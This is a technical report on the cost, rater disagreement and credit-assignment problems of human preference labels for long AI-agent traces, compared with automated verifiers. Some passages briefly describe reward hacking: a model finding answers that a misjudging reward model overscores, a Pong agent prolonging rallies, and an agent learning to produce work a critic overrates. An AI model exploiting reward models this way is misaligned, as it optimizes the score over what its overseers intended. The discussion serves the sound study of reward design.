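# Limits of human preference labels for long agent traces: cost, rater inconsistency and credit assignment

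## How human ratings train an agent, and the case against them

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as running a search, opening a file or filling in a form. The model reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. For the chat assistants of the early 2020s, the reward came indirectly from people who compared answers and marked the better ones. Agents are harder to rate because the rater has to judge a long record of work instead of a single answer. Some researchers therefore want the reward to come from automated checks. They argue that human ratings are expensive, that raters are inconsistent, and that it is hard to tell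 from a rating where a run went wrong.

### What a trace contains

A trace is the full record of one agent run, including the user's request, the model's messages, every tool call and result, and the final output. A rollout is one attempt at a task, and each rollout produces one trace. A step is a single action by the agent together with the response from the tool or environment. Studies count steps differently, so step counts from different papers may not be comparable.

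The last message of a trace can mislead a rater. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing agents, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with "Your flight has been booked". The guide defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. A rater who reads only the closing message can't tell whether it does.

In an invented example, a traveller asks an agent to plan a short trip and book a hotel for two nights at no more than 300 dollars in total. The agent takes 40 steps. At step 9 it reads a listing at 180 dollars a night and records 180 dollars as the price of the whole stay. At step 15 a search for tram times returns an error, which does no harm because the booking doesn't depend on it. At step 22 the agent checks its plan against the budget and finds nothing wrong, because it compares the mistaken 180 dollars with the 300-dollar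 limit. At step 31 the payment page shows a total of 360 dollars, and the agent pays. It spends the remaining nine steps on confirmations and a tidy summary, which gives the cost of the hotel as 180 dollars.

Most of those 40 steps are competent, but the run failed by 60 dollars, and its final message reads like a success. A rater has to find the payment at step 31 or see the card statement to learn that the run failed, and then go back to step 9 to learn why.

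### From comparisons to a reward

The usual way of turning human judgement into a reward predates language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that people can recognise but not easily write as a formula, such as a good backflip. They showed contractors pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a second network to predict the contractors' choices and used its predictions as the reward. Having people score everything the agent did would have been "prohibitively expensive", in their words, because these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With this method, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

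Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method at OpenAI to a broad range of written requests, and the resulting models, called InstructGPT, set the pattern for later assistants. Their training had three stages:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3, the company's language model of the time, to imitate them.
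2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. Each pair, with the verdict on which answer is better, is a preference label. The researchers then fitted a reward model, which is a language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number.
3. The language model wrote answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model so that its expected score rose. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from its starting point, where it might have found answers that scored well only because the reward model misjudged them.

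The second stage depends on a rule that links scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and a judge picks A over B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r and divide through by the strength of A, we get

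P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Equal scores give 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training adjusts the model's scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices. For each pair, it computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the rater picked A and 1.70 if the rater picked B, so an unexpected choice moves the scores much more than an expected one. When raters split evenly over a pair, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero.

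The method therefore already allows for the disagreement among raters that critics complain about. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random on 10% of comparisons, because people still make mistakes even when one option is plainly better. Under that assumption, the 82% above becomes 79%, and the prediction cannot exceed 95%, however large the gap. Random disagreement of this kind weakens the signal in each label, but more labels can make up for it. It is worse if raters tend to overlook the same mistake, because the reward model will learn to overlook it too.

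Between 2017 and 2022, the unit being scored also changed. In the earlier work, a clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for each moment in it, so the network had to learn from judgments of whole clips how much each moment contributed to the result, a problem called credit assignment. In the InstructGPT work, the reward model gave one score to an entire answer, and the episode ended there. A single score doesn't show which parts of the answer earned it, but this matters little for a paragraph of text.

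### From an answer to a trace

The early language-model work used short texts. The appendices of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* give a maximum response length of 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. The contractors' example answers were much shorter, averaging 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts from customers.

Agent traces are far longer than the responses of the InstructGPT period, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, puts at about 500 tokens in the typical case. The survey gives a range of 10 to more than 100 turns for agents, with totals that routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, roughly 260 times the length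 of those earlier responses. Some runs are shorter. The 1,794 coding-agent traces in *Failure as a Process* (2026) average about 35 steps, close to the length of the invented hotel booking.

The Bradley-Terry formula can be applied to two whole traces as A and B. But a rater who compares two 40-step bookings has to read 80 steps, and the training procedure gets only one choice from that comparison. In 2017, contractors took three to five seconds to make the same single choice between two short clips.

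### The argument and its two conclusions

Set out in full, the case against human ratings for long traces runs as follows.

1. Rating each rollout costs too much and takes too long.
2. Raters disagree too often.
3. Neither a verdict on the whole run nor a rater who reads it readily shows which step was at fault.

Therefore, training should use automated or verifier-based rewards.

A verifier automatically scores a trace or its result. It can be a test suite, a check of the end state, or a second model acting as judge. For the hotel booking, it could be a short script that compares the amount charged to the card with 300 dollars.

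The numbered form is a reconstruction that draws on several sources. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), by Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, makes the cost argument most clearly. It covers agents that operate web pages by clicking and typing, in runs from a handful of steps to hundreds. It says that such traces are long and ambiguous, which makes human annotation "both challenging and expensive", and it presents a verifier to do the judging. *Failure as a Process* describes labelling 63,000 steps by hand alone as "prohibitively expensive", the same phrase Christiano's group had used nine years before. For that study, a language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed trace and settled every label.

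The sources discuss rater inconsistency more briefly. Anthropic calls human graders the gold standard but warns that reading traces by hand does not scale, and that fatigue and differences between reviewers can affect the quality of the signal. *OpenReward* (2025), a paper on training reward models for long agent tasks, lists reduced "dependence on subjective human preferences" as an advantage of automatically checkable rewards.

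Zhang illustrates the third premise with the standard example. When one reward covers a whole run and the agent makes its only mistake at turn 3, training penalises the dozens of sound actions that follow as heavily as the mistake. Asking a person to identify the step that caused the failure is not an easy remedy. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a collection of failed agent runs, pairs of annotators who examined the same trace chose the same step only 40.3% of the time.

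Practice has already moved in the direction the argument supports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on a fact such as whether the code passed its tests, as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. This is some evidence that verifiers work where tests exist, but weak evidence for the argument's three premises, since a team with a good test suite would probably use it even if raters were cheap and always agreed.

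The reasoning also has gaps that better data on raters would not close. All three premises concern the faults of human ratings, but the conclusion recommends verifiers. It follows only if verifiers do better on the same counts once someone has paid to build them and measured their mistakes. The third premise gives the least support, because the problem it describes also affects verifiers. A script that finds 360 dollars on the card returns "failed", which identifies step 9 no better than a rater's verdict would. Zhang's complaint is about sparse rewards at the end of a run, whether a person or a script issues them.

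Training on human ratings was designed from the start so that people wouldn't have to score every rollout. They rate a sample of outputs, and a reward model fitted to those ratings scores new outputs automatically. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, for example, ran for 256,000 episodes on prompts with no human labels, and the reward model scored the answers. The cost objection therefore applies to collecting the sample, which may still be too expensive when someone has to read a 100,000-token trace for each rating.

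"Automated rewards" in the conclusion can mean two things. The weak version is that machines should do most of the scoring, while people decide what counts as success and check that the scores track it. The strong version is that training can do without human judgement. Most critics of human ratings hold the weak version. Rosset and colleagues had a human expert design their verifier, and they measure its quality by its agreement with human labels. Anthropic recommends code-based checks where possible, model judges where necessary, and periodic calibration by people.

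Silver and Sutton (2025) come closest to the strong conclusion in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, but they argue for it on other grounds. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate, so their understanding limits what it can learn. This would still be true even if raters were free, instant and in perfect agreement. Silver and Sutton propose taking the reward from the environment instead, using measures such as an exam result or a resting heart rate.

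Even so, Silver and Sutton still give people a role in training. They count a user's report of whether a cake tasted good as a legitimate reward, because it measures a consequence. They would also let users' satisfaction adjust which signals the agent pursues, and they expect "a small amount of human data" to support a large amount of autonomous learning. By this standard, a traveller who judges the hotel plan after seeing the card statement is measuring a consequence, while a contractor who approves the plan at step 22 is prejudging it.

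*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, makes a stronger case for relying on the judgement of users like the traveller. It agrees that the vast majority of agent training now relies on purpose-built verifiers, but finds that these do not fully cover open-ended requests. For such tasks it calls the user the ideal verifier, and it trains on the judgements that users reveal in passing during a conversation. The hotel script would have the same problem if the traveller had asked for "somewhere reasonable". It would have no figure of 300 dollars to compare with the charge, and somebody would have to decide whether 360 was too much.

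## What it costs to rate one long trace

The argument's first premise is that people are too expensive and too slow to rate every rollout. Several research groups have published how long their raters took, but the raters did quite different jobs, and in one case they never saw a trace.

### Measured times and prices

The quickest job was a yes-or-no check. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) built a test for model judges from recordings of people working at a computer, with a median length of 121 steps. They swapped the instructions between pairs of similar recordings so that neither recording did what its new instruction asked. Reviewers at the data company Turing then confirmed each mismatch, spending 212.5 hours on 850 recordings, or 15 minutes each. That is probably close to the minimum for traces of this length, because the recordings last about 12 minutes on average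 and the right answer was always no. Recordings with their original instructions were harder to confirm, and the team discarded 327 of 850 such pairings because it could not resolve the reviewers' concerns.

Finding and describing every error takes longer. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with software engineering and debugging experience went through 148 agent traces. They recorded each error's location, category and severity, quoted the evidence and wrote a description. The traces contained an average of 5.68 errors each. According to the paper's ethics statement, each trace took 30 to 40 minutes and cost $12.66 to annotate.

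An appendix to the same paper gives a much larger total, because machine-learning researchers checked the labels in four more rounds. This brought the time to about 110 minutes for a trace from GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants, and 120 minutes for one from SWE-bench. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in multi-agent systems, puts the cost of the whole process at $38 per trace, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. The lower price appears to cover only the first pass.

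*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports times close to those of TRAIL's first pass, but for less work. Its annotators took about 20 minutes per trace on tau-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests, and about 30 on DA-Code, a set of data-science tasks. Model judges had already flagged suspected errors, so the annotators, three data scientists with more than ten years' experience each, only had to decide whether each flag was right and whether the judge had explained it properly. They skipped traces without any flags, because searching those for errors from scratch would have been slower. Half an hour is therefore a low estimate for fully rating a data-science trace.

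The slowest of these jobs was judging finished work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models for OpenAI on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the work and wrote down their reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Three experts graded each of a model's three attempts at a task, giving nine comparisons per task. Testing one model therefore took 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert time.

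OpenAI's software also recorded that experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time, which is worth $86 at median wages for the occupations. That is about a quarter of the 404 minutes an expert took to do the task from scratch. Grading time can outweigh the time a fast model saves. GPT-4o finished the tasks 327 times as fast as the experts, but they preferred its work only 12.5% of the time. OpenAI estimated that an expert who reviewed each of GPT-4o's attempts and redid the failures would have taken longer than one who worked alone.

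Even a half-hour rating takes about 450 times as long as the few seconds that contractors needed to compare two short clips in 2017.

### Where the time goes

A rater who spends 30 minutes on a long trace reads only part of it. The GAIA traces in TRAIL average about 287,000 raw tokens. At 250 words a minute and three words per four tokens, reading one would take about 14 hours. Raw logs contain a lot of markup and repetition, but even a tenth of that text would take almost an hour and a half. Raters therefore have to skim, and they can miss errors that aren't obvious. In one 115-step recording from AgentHorizon, someone making a logo draws a pentagon instead of the requested triangle, then recolours and exports it exactly as instructed. A reviewer who checks only the colours and the export would miss the wrong shape.

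Some of the evidence a rater needs may be outside the trace. In the hotel booking described earlier, the agent mistook a nightly price for the price of the whole stay. A rater can spot the mistake if the log contains the text of the listing, but if it contains only the agent's note of "180 dollars", the rater has to reopen the listing, which may show a different price by then. To check a coding agent's claim that a program works, a rater may have to recreate the agent's setup and run the program again. Deshpande and colleagues did not check anything outside the trace, and they note that doing so would have added to their times.

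Raters also have to learn the task. About two-thirds of the GDPval tasks came with at least one reference file, and a grader who hasn't read the files can't tell whether the work used them correctly. A first grading took 109 minutes, which suggests that this preparation takes up a good part of the time. A rater who judges several attempts at the same task has to prepare only once.

*MAADBench* describes an earlier dataset that takes this idea further. For each of 637 prompts, an expert wrote one description of how a run was expected to go, and the researchers applied it to all of that prompt's traces. There were about eight traces per prompt, 5,169 in total. This saves a lot of work if there is only one sensible way to do the task. But a request for a hotel has many good answers, so an expert would have to describe all of them or look at each trace.

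### The bill for a training run

Suppose a developer trains an agent for 500 updates, and before each update the agent attempts each of 64 tasks 16 times. Each update uses 1,024 traces, and the whole run uses 512,000. At 30 minutes per trace, rating them all would take 256,000 hours, or 128 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. At TRAIL's price of $12.66 per trace, the ratings would cost about $6.5 million.

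The total depends heavily on what the raters do. The table applies each published figure to the same 512,000 traces. The price of the yes-or-no check assumes a wage of $20 an hour, and the last row uses the average cost that MAADBench reports for labeling failures with OpenAI's o1 model.

| Kind of judgment | Source | Per trace | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no check | Lù and colleagues | 15 minutes, $5 | 128,000 hours, $2.6 million |
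| Error labels, one pass | Deshpande and colleagues | 30–40 minutes, $12.66 | 256,000–341,000 hours, $6.5 million |
| Error labels with four rounds of checking | *MAADBench* | 115 minutes, $38 | 981,000 hours, $19.5 million |
| Expert review of finished work | Patwardhan and colleagues | 109 minutes, $86 | 930,000 hours, $44 million |
| Labels from a model judge | *MAADBench* | $1.80 | $0.9 million |

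Wages explain part of the spread. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, paid trained annotators with about a year's experience 50 RMB (about $7) an hour. The GDPval figures imply $47 an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues say median wages probably understate what their experts would cost. The 256,000 hours would cost about $1.8 million at the lower rate and $12 million at the higher one. But a developer can't simply choose the cheaper raters, because somebody who doesn't write software will struggle to judge a trace from SWE-bench.

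The largest AI companies could afford any of these sums, but most university groups couldn't. Even a large company may have to pay more than once, because it trains an agent many times before it has a version worth releasing. The model judge is cheaper than people in every row, but it can still cost nearly a million dollars.

### Labels that arrive late

Rating a long trace also takes time, and spending more money doesn't eliminate the delay. Reinforcement learning normally uses the current model's own attempts, and each update changes the model. A developer who wants a human label on every trace must either pause training until the labels arrive or use traces from an older version, which gradually become less useful. By the time a rater has worked out that the agent confused a nightly price with a total, the current version may no longer make that mistake, and it may be making new ones that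 nobody has rated.

In the example above, rating the traces for one update takes 512 hours. A team of 64 people working eight-hour days would finish them in a day, so the 500 updates would take about two years of working days. Even with 1,024 raters on call, one for each trace, the labels for each update would still take half an hour. Over the whole run, that adds up to 250 hours, or more than ten days if the raters worked around the clock.

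### Rating a sample instead

All these calculations are based on people rating every trace, but training a reward model requires ratings for only a sample. Rating 5,000 traces, just under 1% of the run, takes 2,500 hours at 30 minutes each and costs about $63,000 at TRAIL's price. The first premise, as critics usually state it, is therefore wrong.

The remaining cost is keeping the reward model up to date. The model learns from the behaviour that raters saw, but the agent's behaviour changes as it trains. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on and on. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

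There is similar evidence from coding agents. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models, which they call critics, to predict whether a coding agent's work would succeed, then had each critic choose the best of four attempts at a problem. A critic trained only on success and failure did 7.0 percentage points better than a random choice when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made the attempts, but 8.1 points worse when Claude Opus 4.5 had made them. These are separate models, so they may differ more than an agent does from one update to the next. But 500 updates can change an agent a great deal, and *MAADBench* also warns that new models may fail in ways that detectors trained on older traces won't catch.

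Fresh labels are affordable on these figures. If people rate another 1,000 traces every 50 updates, the run needs 10,000 labels, which take 5,000 hours and cost about $127,000. Those labels would cover only about 2% of the traces. Fifty raters would need ten hours for each batch, and training could continue with the old reward model while they worked. These figures don't show whether 1,000 labels are enough to correct a reward model that has to judge traces of 100,000 tokens or more.

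Choosing traces carefully should make each label more useful, but it doesn't always help. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, and on some tasks this made the results worse. In Counsel, people looked only at traces that a model judge had flagged. Errors that the judges overlook never reach a person, so a reward model trained on the resulting labels would miss the same kinds of error. Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours checking whether flags are correct over finding what the judges missed. A developer could reduce this risk by adding some randomly chosen traces.

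Another option is to use human labels to test an automated judge. Rosset and colleagues hired outside annotators to label 106 traces, two per trace, after a practice round of ten traces with known answers. They kept their labelled sets small because of the cost. A hundred or so traces are probably too few to train a reward model, but they roughly show how often a judge agrees with people.

People still have to read the whole trace to check machine-drafted labels fully. In *Failure as a Process*, the two reviewers had to read each of the 1,184 failed traces from beginning to end.

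### Learning from what users do

People who use an agent for real work leave signs of whether they were satisfied, without anyone paying a rater. Wang and colleagues trained a critic on such signs. They divided 38,241 conversations between users and a coding agent into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declares the work finished.

The team used two measures of success. The first was whether a project accepted the pull request (a proposed set of code changes) containing the agent's work. The second, which they call code survival, is the share of the lines written in a segment that remain in the final accepted version. Only 6% of the segments had a known pull-request outcome, and only 4% had a survival score. These measures also arrive late, because nobody knows which lines will survive until the project accepts the change. They are noisy too,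 because a user may rewrite correct code for reasons of taste, or accept faulty code and find the bug a month later.

To use the other segments as well, the researchers drew up a rubric of 24 features that a reader can observe in the conversation. Some describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Others describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a demand to undo the changes. OpenAI's o3 model marked these features in every segment without seeing whether the work had succeeded. The team then trained a small language model to predict the 24 features and, where a label existed, the outcome. Its training data included 4,266 segments with survival scores, so this reward model was trained on a few thousand outcome labels, supplemented by a large number of machine labels. The trained critic scores a segment in about one second, while o3 took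 17 seconds.

The researchers first tested the critic on real conversations that it had not seen. Given one segment whose code survived in full and one whose code didn't, it scored the successful one higher about 69% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the critic is useful but far from reliable. A critic trained only on benchmark problems, with test results as its labels, scored the successful segment higher 45% of the time. Passing tests is evidently different from satisfying users, so a developer who wants to satisfy users can't rely on test results as labels.

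The critic was better at choosing between attempts. On 148 SWE-bench problems where some of eight attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a version trained without the rubric and 57.9% for a random choice. The rubric also helped when the agent changed, since the critic trained with it beat a random choice on attempts by both Sonnet and Opus. In another test, the system accepted the first attempt that scored above a fixed threshold. It stopped after 1.35 attempts on average and still did 17.7 points better than a random choice.

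These results depend on details of the training. A version trained to predict the exact share of surviving lines, rather than whether all of them survived, was correct 45.6% of the time, which is worse than picking at random.

The gains were smaller when the researchers used the critic to select training data. They took a model that solved 233 of 500 SWE-bench problems and trained it further on segments that the critic had scored highly. It then solved 239, compared with 231 after training on random segments. Differences of six or eight problems could easily be due to chance. When they instead trained it on the same number of segments whose code had survived in full, it solved 252, so the real outcomes were more useful than the critic's predictions.

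Wang and colleagues did not report using the critic's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. That would be a harder test, because the agent would learn to produce whatever scores well, including work the critic scores too highly. The approach also requires records from a product that many people already use, so the developer of a new agent would have to pay raters for the first few thousand labels.

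## How far raters agree on a whole trace

The argument's second premise is that people disagree too often for their judgments to serve as a reward. In published studies of agents, two raters agree on between about 70% and nearly all of the cases. Much of this variation depends on what the researchers asked raters to judge and how precisely they defined success.

### Why two raters disagree

One rater may have missed something, such as the $360 charge in the hotel booking. The charge is a fact, so the two raters should agree once both have seen it.

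Raters who have seen the whole trace can still disagree if the instructions are unclear. Rosset and colleagues give two examples from web tasks. In one, a user asks where the NeurIPS 2025 conference is taking place, and the agent leaves out the secondary venue in Mexico City. In the other, a user wants a table booked through resy.com, and the agent books it through opentable.com. Two raters could read either trace correctly and still disagree about whether the agent succeeded. Rosset and colleagues decided to judge by the user's primary intent, which favours counting the restaurant booking as a success.

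Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested model judges on 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers, phones and websites. Another doubtful case arose when an agent gave the right answer without finding or checking it in the environment, which they counted as a failure. Before any agent started work, annotators wrote about 1,500 task instructions, and colleagues removed those that were ambiguous, impossible to answer or did not fit the software, leaving about 800. Even careful screening misses some unclear tasks. In GDPval, the experts who graded the work rated about 8% of the tasks as underspecified, although each had already passed at least three reviews.

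Other disagreements are about taste. The GDPval experts compared finished work and often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert who cares most about layout and one who starts by checking the sums can rank the same two slide decks in opposite orders, and reading more carefully won't resolve their disagreement.

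Finally, a rater may be inconsistent with himself. He might pass a trace on Monday and fail it on Friday because he is tired, or because the trace he read just before it was much better.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of traces on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be misleadingly high when one verdict is much more common than the other. If nearly every run fails, two raters who mark nearly every trace as a failure without reading it will agree nearly all the time.

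Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. Suppose two raters each pass 20% of traces and give the same verdict on 85%. If they guessed at those rates, they would both pass a trace 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both fail it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.53. If each had passed half the traces, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

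The correction matters for training because the agent learns to repeat the runs that passed, and passes are less reliable than failures. Each of these two raters passes 40 of 200 traces. They disagree on 30, which leaves 25 that both pass. The second rater confirms 145 of the first rater's 160 failures (91%) but only 25 of the 40 passes (63%).

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups of raters, to graded scales and to data with missing ratings. Both measures depend on how common each verdict is, so a kappa from one set of traces isn't directly comparable with a kappa from another.

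### How often raters agree

Rosset and colleagues sent outside annotators 106 web traces, which are part of the CUAVerifierBench dataset. Each annotator saw the task, a list of criteria and the trace, and judged whether a reasonable user would consider the task done (outcome) and how well the agent had worked, leaving aside obstacles beyond its control (process). An agent that runs into a login wall and reports it can therefore pass on process but fail on outcome.

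On the 103 traces with exactly two raters, the raters agreed on the outcome 79.6% of the time (kappa 0.57) and on the process 72.8% of the time (kappa 0.45). They also scored each trace from 0 to 1 against the criteria. When scores of 0.8 or more counted as a pass, agreement fell to 68.9% and kappa to 0.36. Part of that drop comes from the cutoff, because scores of 0.75 and 0.85 are close but produce opposite verdicts. The two scores for a trace differed by 0.21 on average.

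The 79.6% figure comes from only 103 traces, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. Still, all three results suggest that people agree more readily on whether an agent succeeded than on whether it worked well, so asking about the outcome should give developers more consistent labels.

Agreement was higher in an earlier study of web agents. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled 1,302 traces and settled disagreements by discussion. To measure agreement, a second annotator labelled the traces GPT-4o produced on WebArena, a set of tasks on six self-hosted websites. For 89.3% of these traces, the two annotators agreed on whether the agent had succeeded. The experts judged 27% of all the traces in the study successful. If the same rate held for the traces labelled twice, chance agreement would be about 60% and kappa about 0.73.

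Many of the AgentRewardBench traces were probably easy to judge, because a rater doesn't need to search for a subtle mistake in a run that stopped before finishing. Rosset and colleagues later found that 707 of the 1,302 traces ran past their step limit, and that the annotators had marked 94% of those as failures.

Runs that look finished are harder to judge. Rosset's team had an expert review 30 traces in which the agent had stopped within its limit and the original annotators had recorded a success. The expert rejected eight of those success labels. In one case, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

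Eight out of 30 is 27%, but the sample is so small that the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Rosset and colleagues call this a false positive rate, a term that usually means the share of failed traces that a rater passes. Here it means the share of passed traces that another expert would fail. One person from a rival project did the check using that project's guidelines, so some of the eight may reflect a stricter standard rather than an oversight. Even the phone screenshot could have passed with a rater who read "desktop" loosely.

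Sun and colleagues put more effort into resolving disagreements. Three annotators read every trace independently, and their verdict stood only if it was unanimous. Otherwise, two senior reviewers examined the trace together and decided, a method the team preferred to a majority vote. The researchers discarded some traces instead of forcing a label. The process took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each trace they kept.

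The traces on which people disagreed were also hard for model judges. Sun and colleagues tested 27 model judges on a difficult subset of 284 traces, most of which had divided the annotators. The best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and average accuracy was 52%. A developer who replaced human raters with a model judge would therefore still get unreliable verdicts on many of the same traces.

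The lowest agreement on an overall verdict is the 71% that Patwardhan and colleagues report between experts in GDPval. The experts compared a model's work with a human professional's and could call a tie. GDPval counted a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement, so the experts gave identical verdicts less than 71% of the time. Two people choosing at random between a win, a loss and a tie would score 56% on this measure.

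GDPval's experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's and less likely to be preferred. When one side nearly always wins, raters often agree by chance. For example, two graders who independently picked the professional's work at random 87.5% of the time, with no ties, would agree on 78% of comparisons. As models improve, comparisons become closer, and raters will probably disagree more often.

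Disagreement over a close comparison may not do much harm. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts to rate how bad its work was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In about half, the expert found it acceptable but weaker, and in 29%, bad or catastrophic. Many of the disputed comparisons were therefore probably between two usable pieces of work. If experts really are divided over two such pieces, a reward model should score them about equally.

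### How often raters are wrong

Agreement rates don't directly show how often raters are wrong, but a simple model gives an estimate. Assume that every trace has a correct verdict, that there are only two possible verdicts, and that each rater independently gets it wrong with the same probability e. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

At 71% agreement, e is about 17.6%, and a majority vote of three such raters is right about 92% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for the three agreement rates above.

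| Judgement | Source | Agreement | Error of one rater | Error of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of a web task, GPT-4o on WebArena | Lù and colleagues | 89.3% | 5.7% | 0.9% |
| Success of a web task, CUAVerifierBench | Rosset and colleagues | 79.6% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| Comparison of finished work, GDPval | Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | 17.6% | 8.2% |

Three raters cost three times as much as one, but the developer can save some of that, and get the same verdicts, by calling the third only when the first two disagree. At 71% agreement, the third rater is needed for 29% of traces, so each verdict takes 2.29 ratings on average.

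Voting isn't always the best use of money. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two versions of an agent is better, and each succeeds about half the time. If single raters are wrong 17.6% of the time, the measured difference between the versions shrinks to about 65% of its true size, because errors on both sides partly cancel it. The developer then needs about 2.4 times as many ratings as with perfect raters. Getting two ratings for every trace, and a third when those two disagree, raises that to about 3.3 times. If extra traces are cheap, rating many traces once each is the better choice. Voting is more useful when each verdict has to be right, for example when the labels will be used to test a verifier.

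These assumptions don't always hold. When they do, inconsistent raters make training more expensive, but the labels remain useful. Inconsistency then adds to the cost problem and isn't a separate reason to give up human ratings.

GDPval breaks two of them. Its experts could call a tie, so 17.6% is only a rough estimate of their error rate. More importantly, a question of taste may have no correct answer. If experts prefer different slide decks because their tastes differ, a vote shows only which preference is more common.

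The assumption of independent errors is the most doubtful, because raters tend to overlook the same things. Suppose the overcharge in the hotel booking is so easy to miss that each rater has a 60% chance of overlooking it. A majority of three will miss it 65% of the time, slightly more often than a single rater. If only one rater notices the charge, the other two outvote him. In a discussion, he could show them the payment page, which is a good reason to let raters confer, as Lù and colleagues and Sun and colleagues did.

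The AgentRewardBench labels suggest that shared oversights are a problem. If its raters had made independent errors 5.7% of the time, about 5% of the successes among finished runs would be false, or one or two in a sample of 30. Even if all their errors had been on finished runs, the sample should contain only about three false successes, but the later expert rejected eight. Some of the excess may come from the difference in standards, but an agreement rate can't reveal shared mistakes, because two raters who make the same mistake count as agreeing.

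AgentRewardBench, CUAVerifierBench, OSReward and GDPval all measure agreement between different people, so they don't separate random slips from lasting differences in taste, standards or reading habits. More ratings can average out random slips, but they can't settle what counts as success. Having raters judge the same trace twice would help separate the two. If all disagreement came from random slips, raters would disagree with themselves as often as with colleagues. If they nearly always repeated their own verdicts, most disagreements would have to come from lasting differences.

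### Asking narrower questions

People agree far more when the question has a stated answer. In *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, three domain experts graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. They marked each of a long list of criteria as met or not met, rather than giving an overall verdict. Any two of them gave the same mark 99.8% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for three or more raters, was 0.996.

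The researchers expected this high agreement because their criteria are factual checks. A criterion might give the correct value of a calculation and the allowed error, or specify a field that a form must contain. The study left out the less important criteria, so agreement could be lower on minor points of formatting. It also dropped some of the checks that good work passed easily, so the high figure doesn't come from many obvious passes.

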